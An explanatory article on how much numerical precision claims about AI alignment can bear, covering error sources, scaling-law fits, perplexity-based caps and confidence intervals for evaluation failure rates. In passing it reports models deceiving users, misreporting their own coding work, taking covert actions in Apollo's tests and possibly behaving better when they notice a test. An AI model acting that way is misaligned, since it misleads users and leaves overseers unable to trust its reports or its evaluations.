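# How Much Numerical Precision Claims About AI Alignment Can Bear

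## What numerical precision means and where error comes from

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A system is also called aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users mean it to do, without deceiving them or working around the limits they set. Companies, researchers and governments often make claims about alignment in numbers. They report the share of tests that a model failed, fit curves to its performance, put probabilities on catastrophe and prove theorems about idealized agents. The evidence behind these figures varies a great deal, and the number of digits in a figure is a poor guide to how good its evidence is.

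Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot "deceives users 3.0% of the time", a figure much like those companies publish. By the usual rounding convention, 3% covers anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, while 3.0% covers only 2.95% to 3.05%, a range one tenth as wide. For a service that handles a million conversations a day, 3% would mean 25,000 to 35,000 deceptive conversations daily, while 3.0% would mean 29,500 to 30,500.

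Reporting a chatbot's deception rate to one decimal place also implies that the terms of the claim are defined just as precisely. Someone had to decide whether "I double-checked this" counts as deception when the chatbot checked once, whether to count messages or whole conversations, and which users to include. If any of those choices could move the figure by half a percentage point, the digit after the decimal point carries no information about how often the chatbot deceives people.

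Precision is how finely a claim distinguishes possibilities. A figure of 3.0% is more precise than 3%, which is more precise than "a few percent". Accuracy is how close a claim comes to the truth. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) illustrates the difference with a marksman who has a defective gun sight. The shots cluster tightly but well away from the bullseye, so precision is high and accuracy is low. Data can also be accurate but imprecise, when scattered measurements still give a reliable picture of the thing measured.

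JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, defines precision as the agreement among repeated measurements, rather than the number of digits reported. The two are easy to confuse, because someone whose instrument reads 3.0 ten times in a row may be tempted to report the decimal. Detail that the evidence does not support is called spurious precision.

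Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of a thousand events, about thirty should occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

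### Three sources of error

The chatbot figure can be wrong because of sampling error, poor validity or model error. They have different causes and different remedies.

Sampling error comes from observing only some of the possible cases. If the company read a thousand conversations and found thirty deceptive ones, another thousand might have given it twenty-four or thirty-seven. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Many researchers don't report this uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability.

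A measurement is valid if it captures the property that people say it measures. An AI evaluation, which is a set of tasks or prompts used to measure what a model can do or tends to do, may measure something other than what its name suggests. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.5 model a score of 0.868 for handling hateful content. The company investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its policies. Although the score had three decimal places, it reflected how the test treated translation.

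A test can also be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, measures how often models misreport their own work on coding tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in ordinary use. It reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. That ratio would hold in ordinary use only if the tasks inflated both models' rates by about the same factor, which nobody has shown. The weaker claim that Astra is the more honest of the two requires only that the selection of tasks did not reverse their order.

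Model error comes from assuming the wrong equation, structure or list of possibilities. ("Model" here means the analyst's description of the world, not the AI.) If the chatbot deceives users in 1% of ordinary chats and 21% of long coding sessions, and coding makes up a tenth of its use, the overall rate is 3.0%. The company could measure that rate perfectly and still get next year's forecast wrong by assuming the rate is a fixed property of the chatbot. If coding grows to a fifth of use, the rate rises to 5.0% even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

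Costanza and colleagues rework an earlier study of the value of an acre of Louisiana wetland. The study estimated annual values to the cent, at $10.85 an acre for shrimp and $128.30 for storm protection. But the best estimates of an acre's total present value ranged from $2,429 to $17,000. Most of that sevenfold spread came from two choices that better data on shrimp could not settle: what discount rate to apply to future benefits, and whether to value the wetland by what people would pay or by the solar energy it captures.

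Experts are prone to overlook such choices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies on hundreds of scientists to judge uncertain findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns them that experts tend to underestimate "structural uncertainty", which arises from incomplete understanding or from competing ways of framing a system.

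More data helps with only one of these problems. The gap between an estimate and the truth can be written roughly as

estimate − truth = validity error + model error + sampling error

and only the sampling error depends on the number of cases, *n*. For a failure rate *p* it has a typical size of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a hundred times as many conversations cuts it to a tenth. The other two terms do not contain *n*. JCGM makes the same point with the concept of trueness, the closeness between a reference value and the average of infinitely many repeated measurements. Trueness depends on systematic error and has nothing to do with random error. Even an endless series of readings leaves the defective sight defective.

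Suppose the company's test provokes deception in 3% of conversations, while the rate in everyday use is 1%. With three deceptive conversations in a hundred, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5% and happens to include the everyday rate. With thirty in a thousand, it runs from about 2% to 4%, and with three thousand in a hundred thousand, from 2.9% to 3.1%. As the company collects more data, the interval narrows around the test rate and no longer includes the everyday rate. The interval is still correct as a statement about the test, but it is misleading if someone reads it as a statement about users.

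*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports a real figure with this structure, the rate of covert actions averaged over 24 test environments. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, could make that average more precise by running each environment ten times as often, but it would still cover only those 24 environments, weighted as the testers chose. GPT-5 also showed awareness that its alignment was being tested in 14% of samples, and Apollo Research could not rule out that it behaves better when tested than elsewhere.

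The size of the other errors relative to sampling error varies by subject. In a well-run opinion poll or drug trial, sampling error may be a large part of the total. Costanza and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar as saying that in environmental health, random variability is "simply swamped by other kinds of uncertainties". Deception by AI systems looks closer to environmental health, because researchers still dispute how to define deception, which tests to use, and how a model behaves when it notices a test.

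### When a digit is worth keeping

A digit is worth keeping in a claim if rounding it away would make predictions or decisions worse. If the company will withhold the chatbot only when deception exceeds 5%, it would release the chatbot whether the reported rate was 3% or 3.0%, so the decimal can go. But if it must choose between two otherwise equal models, one at 3.0% and one at 3.4%, rounding both to 3% would remove the only reason to prefer one, so the decimal is worth keeping, provided that the difference is real.

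That proviso is harder to meet than it looks, because subtracting one quantity from another of similar size magnifies the relative uncertainty. Costanza and colleagues subtract 92 from 95, each uncertain by 1, and get 3, uncertain by 2. An error of about 1% in each quantity becomes an error of two thirds in the difference. Ranking AI models by small gaps between high scores has the same problem.

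Researchers can run the test on past predictions by rounding the figures and checking whether they match what happened less well. Friedman, Baker and colleagues did this with 888,328 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and found that rounding made them less accurate. The test can therefore reveal too little precision as well as too much. For example, a company that knows its rate is near 3% but writes "rarely" leaves out information that readers could use.

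An old version of this idea appears in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which says that an educated person looks for precision "just so far as the nature of the subject admits". Aristotle thought it equally foolish to accept merely probable reasoning from a mathematician and to demand strict proofs from an orator. People usually cite the remark to show that the subject limits precision, but a few chapters later Aristotle adds that the purpose limits it too. A carpenter and a geometer both study the right angle, and the carpenter needs it only as exactly as the work requires. The rounding test combines the two limits, so a digit passes only if the evidence allows it to improve a prediction and the purpose requires that improvement.

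### A scale of precision

A claim can be more precise than "rarely" without being as precise as "3.0%". Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six levels of precision, labelled A to F, and ask IPCC authors to choose the one that conveys the most information their evidence allows. At A, the variable is ambiguous or its causes are poorly known, and authors should describe the evidence without assigning a level of confidence. At B they can give the sign of an effect, at C its order of magnitude, at D a range, at E a probability and at F a full probability distribution. Many claims about AI are single measured values, so the version below replaces E with a point estimate and a stated error. It also places A below the scale, for cases where no quantitative claim is possible.

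| Level | What the speaker commits to | The chatbot claim at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | Which way something differs or changes | It deceives users less often than the previous version |
| Order of magnitude | The nearest power of ten | Nearer to one conversation in a hundred than to one in ten or one in a thousand |
| Range | A lower and an upper bound, with a probability where possible | Between 1% and 6% |
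| Point estimate with error | A central value and its likely distance from the truth | 3%, give or take 1 percentage point |
| Full probability distribution | A probability for every possible value, including extreme ones | Most likely near 3%, with a 5% chance of exceeding 6% and a 1% chance of exceeding 10% |

Each step down the table requires more evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors who give an order of magnitude to state their assumptions and to judge how well supported any assumption is if the estimate is sensitive to it. Authors who give a range should explain what determines the outer bounds and estimate the role of structural uncertainty. They should give a probability or a distribution only where their confidence is "high" or "very high".

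IPCC authors rate confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They express likelihood separately as a probability, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. They also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Someone might answer "fifty-fifty" about both a fair coin and an unexamined AI system, but the evidence justifies that answer only for the coin.

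The scheme's weak point is that authors rate their own findings. Mastrandrea and colleagues require a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each judgment, and suggest that team members write down their estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it. A team that shares a mistaken picture of the climate could follow all of this advice and still report too narrow a range.

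### Recording where a number came from

A level on the scale describes the form of a claim but not how people produced the number, and later readers rarely find out. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) describes a notation meant to keep that information attached to the number. The letters in NUSAP stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the "plus or minus". Assessment is a judgment of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a set of scores for the process that produced it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty.

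Costanza and colleagues score pedigree from 0 to 4 on each of three criteria: the theory behind the number, the data, and the degree of acceptance among experts. For theory, 4 means an established theory with known causal mechanisms and 1 means simple correlations. For data, 4 means controlled experiments, 2 means indirect measurements, and 0 means pure guesses. Dividing the total of the three scores by 12 gives a grade between 0 and 1.

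The worked example for NUSAP starts with a forecast by the World Resources Institute, a research organization, that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over about forty years. In NUSAP notation, this becomes 3 °C ±50% [0.5]. The midpoint of the original range is 3.05, but it is rounded to 3 because NUSAP requires the digits of the numeral to fit the spread. The 0.5 comes from scores of 2 each for a computational model, calculated data and medium acceptance.

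The grade is itself imprecise. Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Indicators*, had earlier graded the same forecast using a four-score version of the scheme and rated its assessment "Low", because they were judging its usefulness to policymakers rather than its scientific reliability. Averaging the scores also assumes that the step from a guess to a calculation is worth as much as the step from field data to an experiment. Costanza and colleagues call the grade a suggestive index rather than a measured quantity, and warn against using it in elaborate mathematics.

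Even so, filling in the slots changes the chatbot claim. The unit has to be a percentage of something, so "of the time" must be replaced. In the example, thirty of the thousand test conversations were deceptive. If the claim is about the test, the data come from a controlled experiment and might score 4, with 1 for theory, since nobody has established the mechanism, and 3 for acceptance: 3% of test conversations, ±1 point [0.7]. If the claim is about everyday use, the same data are an indirect measurement and score 2, and acceptance might fall to 2 because experts disagree about whether such tests carry over: 3% of all conversations, ±1 point [0.4]. The spread is the same in both entries because it describes only the scatter of the data, and it is too wide to justify writing 3.0% in either.

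## Scaling laws: close fits and uncertain extrapolation

Developers also track pretraining loss, which can be measured without the kind of judgment needed to decide which conversations count as deceptive. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. It assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average of these values, usually over text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

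Loss falls smoothly as developers build larger models and train them on more text. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to that decline. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers train many small models, fit the equation to their losses and extrapolate to the large model. The equation often matches the small models very closely, but that doesn't guarantee it will hold at sizes nobody has tried.

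### The equation

The most widely used form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training reveals how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". The second term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink.

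Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five constants as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.8172, 0.0815 and 0.0752, for a total of about 1.97. Doubling the model's size would reduce the second term by 21% but the total loss by less than 1%.

To fit the equation, researchers train hundreds of models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the final loss of each. An optimizer, a program that improves a guess step by step, then searches for the constants that bring the equation closest to the recorded losses. Besiroglu and colleagues measured closeness with the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. They estimated the uncertainty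 with a bootstrap, in which they drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the equation, and did this 4,000 times to see how much the constants varied.

### The Chinchilla intervals

In 2020 a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan published scaling laws that guided the size of GPT-3 and several later models. These laws implied that most of any increase in compute, the total arithmetic used in training, should go toward a larger model. In 2022, after training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead that model size and training data should grow at equal rates, and that existing models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar compute.

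Hoffmann and colleagues reached their advice by three methods, the third of which was fitting the equation above. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size N against data D. The model size that minimizes loss under that constraint grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Their fit put a between 0.454 and 0.455.

That interval was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered the runs from a chart, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. Their 80% interval for *a* was about 0.05 wide, about fifty times the published width. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published one would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The published intervals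 were also inconsistent with each other. The matching exponent for data had an interval of 0.542 to 0.543, and the two exponents must add up to 1, but no value in that interval adds up to 1 with any value in the interval for *a*.

One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that further improvement fell below the optimizer's stopping threshold, and it stopped early in the original fit and in every round of the bootstrap. The original refits agreed because none had moved far from its starting point, whereas the 4,000 refits in the replication scattered because each had reached its own optimum.

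The second fault was too little precision. The paper gave β as 0.28, but its source file contained 0.2849. The equation raises the number of tokens to that power, so with 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap between the published equation and the data.

Correcting these errors changed the practical advice less than their size might suggest. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with all three. Developers who had followed the paper's main recommendation did not need to change anything, but anyone who had taken the equation's constants from the paper, as some scaling theorists did, was using wrong values.

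### How errors in an exponent grow

Suppose one study finds that the best model size grows as C^0.50, another finds C^0.57, and both agree on the best size at today's small scale. After compute grows by five orders of magnitude, the first predicts a model 10^2.5 ≈ 316 times as large and the second predicts one 10^2.85 ≈ 708 times as large, which differ by a factor of about 2.2. In general, a gap of Δa between exponents becomes a factor of 10^(kΔa) after *k* orders of magnitude of compute growth. Over five orders of magnitude, predictions from the two ends of the interval that Hoffmann and colleagues published would differ by about 1%, while those from the ends of the corrected interval differ by a factor of nearly 1.8.

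According to the equation of Besiroglu and colleagues, making a Chinchilla-sized model 2.2 times too large for its compute budget raises the loss only from about 1.974 to 1.980. A model of the right size would reach 1.980 with about a fifth less compute. Near the optimum, a wide range of sizes gives almost the same loss, so the equation predicts the loss much better than the best size. The oversized model would still cost more than twice as much to run for every user.

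The choice of experimental set-up can change an exponent much more than sampling error does. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to find out why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed. They imitated the 2020 set-up, then changed one thing at a time. After each change, they refitted the law and predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, which was about 23,000 times the largest budget in their own experiments.

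| Set-up | Exponent *a* (95% interval) | Predicted best size (95% interval) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) | 0.999 |
| Counts the computation in the last layer | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) | 0.998 |
| Shortens the warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) | 0.993 |
| Matches learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) | 0.998 |
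| Tunes the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) | 0.997 |

R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, is at least 0.993 in every row. All five laws fit closely by this measure, but their predictions range from 77 billion to 3 trillion parameters. No two of the five intervals for size overlap, because each covers only sampling error and not the choice of set-up.

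The faults were mundane. The 2020 team left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is about 10% of the total in the experiment's larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Its warmup, the opening phase in which training gradually speeds up, lasted so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended. Both faults distorted the results for small models most, which tilted the fitted line. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay, the gradual slowing of training towards its end, but Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference.

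Even with a sound set-up, forecasts become less certain further from the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the equation several times to independent samples, each consisting of 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agree well near the data but diverge further out, mainly because the estimates of E vary so much. At small scale the other two terms still make up much of the loss, so the data hardly constrain E. Far beyond the data those terms have almost vanished, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of E.

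The same study shows how this can reverse a decision. It compared two versions of the standard language-model architecture that rescale signals at different points in the network. When each version had its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed, and the version that had done worse in the experiments was eventually predicted to do better. The curves did not cross when the two versions shared one E. The experiments could not settle which assumption was right, so Lourie and colleagues relied on the comparison near the data. The version it favoured had also been easier to train.

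They are still optimistic about small experiments. With only 4 or 16 training configurations at each size, they found no visible law, but with 256 they found an accurate one, which they tested on a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest in the fit. Many failed scaling laws may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than a lack of regularity. This supports extrapolating by a factor of ten with some confidence, but not by a factor of ten thousand. Zhao and Ren (2026) similarly argue in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that an exponent describes only one family of models over the range in which researchers measured it. The same warning applies to other extrapolated trends, such as growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

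### From loss to abilities

Loss matters to most people only as a guide to whether a model will be able to answer medical questions or write working software, which researchers call downstream tasks. A downstream scaling law predicts a model's score on such a task from its loss. Researchers often assume that this relation becomes a straight line after a simple transformation.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close linear fit for only 18, or 39%. On some of the others, scores got worse as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Some showed no trend or were too noisy to reveal one, and some stayed flat before jumping suddenly. Sudden jumps are the most difficult case for safety because they can't be foreseen from small models' scores.

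The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and models and could differ for others, since some tasks that scaled erratically in that set scaled cleanly in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho also allow that better methods may make downstream scaling more regular.

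The difficulty arises partly because average loss discards information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is much better at arithmetic and the other at French. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast task scores from a model's losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for conventional curves, even though those curves used the true future loss. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual results, so its stated uncertainty was close to right. This is better evidence for a forecast than a high R², because it comes from results that were not used to train the network.

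Models trained on the same data strongly tend to have equal abilities when they have equal loss, whatever their size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 study. To find out which of two designs is better, developers can then compare losses without predicting any particular ability. The pattern doesn't hold when the training data differ, as they do between companies and between model generations.

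### What a loss curve says about alignment

Predicting a swindler's next sentence lowers a model's pretraining loss just as much as predicting an honest adviser's. A model with low loss has learned a great deal about how both kinds of people write, but we can't tell from the loss which of them it will resemble when someone asks it for advice. Much of that depends on training that happens after the pretraining loss is measured. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and developers reward the results they want, which shapes both its abilities and its conduct.

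A loss curve can still be indirectly relevant to safety if lower loss means greater ability and greater ability would let a misaligned system do more harm. OpenAI's leaders based a policy proposal on this link in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining results and argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.97 gives a perplexity of about 7.2. A model with that perplexity is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens.

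Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

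Good arguments support the measure. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so measuring prediction comes close to measuring the source of that intelligence. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

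Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argued that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, and that a cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. By Lorica's account, Kaplan also warned that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train models.

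*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply, lists the figures behind the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Measuring the loss to more decimal places would not fix this, because the error lies in using loss to measure capability.

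It is possible to estimate how much a cap would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this held at the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it would, particularly once a cap had made other kinds of training the only way forward. The interval doesn't account for that change because it reflects how companies behaved without a cap.

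Comparing companies raises a more basic problem, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring loss per character removes that discrepancy, but the companies would still have to agree on a text, and the CoQA result shows that the choice of text can change which model looks better. These problems are smaller for tracking one company's progress, and Don't Worry About the Vase suggests starting there.

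The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Setting the first threshold as Altman and Brockman describe it would also require an estimate of the loss at which people can no longer monitor a model. Scaling laws relate loss to size, data and sometimes test scores, but not to how well people can monitor a model. Unless developers measure that separately, on models with different losses and different amounts of reinforcement learning, a threshold such as 0.85 can mean only "somewhat below today's models".

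## Failure rates from test counts

To measure how often a model misbehaves, testers usually run it through many trials, decide whether it failed each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of trials. Six failures in 200 trials give a rate of 3.0%. If the trials are independent, testers can estimate the sampling error of that rate from the two counts alone, without fitting a curve.

### The standard error of a rate

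Score each trial 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the true failure rate, so that the average score is *p*. A failure lies 1 − *p* above the average and happens with probability *p*. A success lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of failures in *n* trials has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of failures by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the typical size of the sampling error given earlier, which statisticians call the standard error:

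SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Six failures in 200 trials give an estimate of 0.03 for the unknown *p*, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The usual 95% interval is therefore 3.0% plus or minus 2.4 points, or 0.6% to 5.4%.

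The weakness of this method is that it uses the measured rate to calculate that rate's own uncertainty. If the true rate were 6%, the standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 1.2, and six failures in 200 would not be very surprising. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the problem by calculating a separate standard error for every candidate value of *p*. It keeps each value for which

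|0.03 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/200)

The solutions range from 1.4% to 6.4%, so 200 trials can't distinguish a model that fails once in 70 cases from one that fails once in 16. The interval extends further above 3.0% than below it because a higher true rate produces more scatter. The testers would need about 450,000 trials to justify the zero in "3.0%".

### Related questions and paired comparisons

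Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error then describes how much the score would change if the testers had drawn other questions from that pool. But questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

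The clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get grouped questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to a model's results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. With the larger standard error, the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

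A safety test that rewords each of ten scenarios ten times has the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured its size with school mathematics problems built from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but in the second case only 51% of them contained the score for the whole pool.

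Clustering the errors helps less when a test has very few groups. In Qiu's experiment, intervals that allowed for clustering by resampling whole templates contained the pool score only 85% of the time with ten templates. When the coding tasks all came from a single software project, the intervals never contained the pool score, because a sample from one project has no information about how projects differ. To correct this, Qiu estimates the similarity within groups from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on both sets of problems.

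Comparisons between models offer a chance to reduce the error. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models score lower, but the gap between them may hardly change. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between their scores, question by question. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts this correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the answers halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of questions.

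Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models. Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual test, but loses by 2.5 on a mathematics test. Only the loss is distinguishable from chance, so the two wins don't show that Dreadnought is the better model. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, the coding test has 164, and the multilingual test has 250, each in ten languages.

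Power analysis turns the calculation around to find how many questions a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω²/δ²

In this formula, δ is the difference the testers want to detect and ω² is the variance of the question-by-question differences between the models. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Miller takes ω² = 1/9 and finds that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. That figure is more precise than its inputs justify. Miller derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, which requires only 727 questions. The practical advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions does not depend on this error.

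Suppose one chatbot deceives users in 3.0% of conversations and another in 3.4%. Power analysis shows that a company choosing between them would need about 30,000 independent conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### When the sample is small

Many evaluations of advanced abilities contain only tens or hundreds of questions, because experts have to write and check each one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are usually too narrow for tests of that size. They simulated 80,000 evaluations, each with a known success rate and 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to 95% even in the smaller tests.

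The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and it can be much larger for the rare failures that safety tests often concern. If a model fails in 1% of cases, a test with 100 trials has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 0%, so the usual method misses the true rate more than a third of the time.

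Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution after *s* failures in *n* trials is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), which statistical software can evaluate. For six failures in 200 trials, its central 95% also runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

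Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues reply that with a flat prior the result depends mostly on the data, and that their intervals generally performed as well as the usual ones even when they simulated models that were mostly very good or very bad. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method achieved the right coverage, though its main trial favoured it because the simulated data followed the model it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the usual formula works for thousands of independent questions, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, since that depends on the case.

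### Variation from run to run

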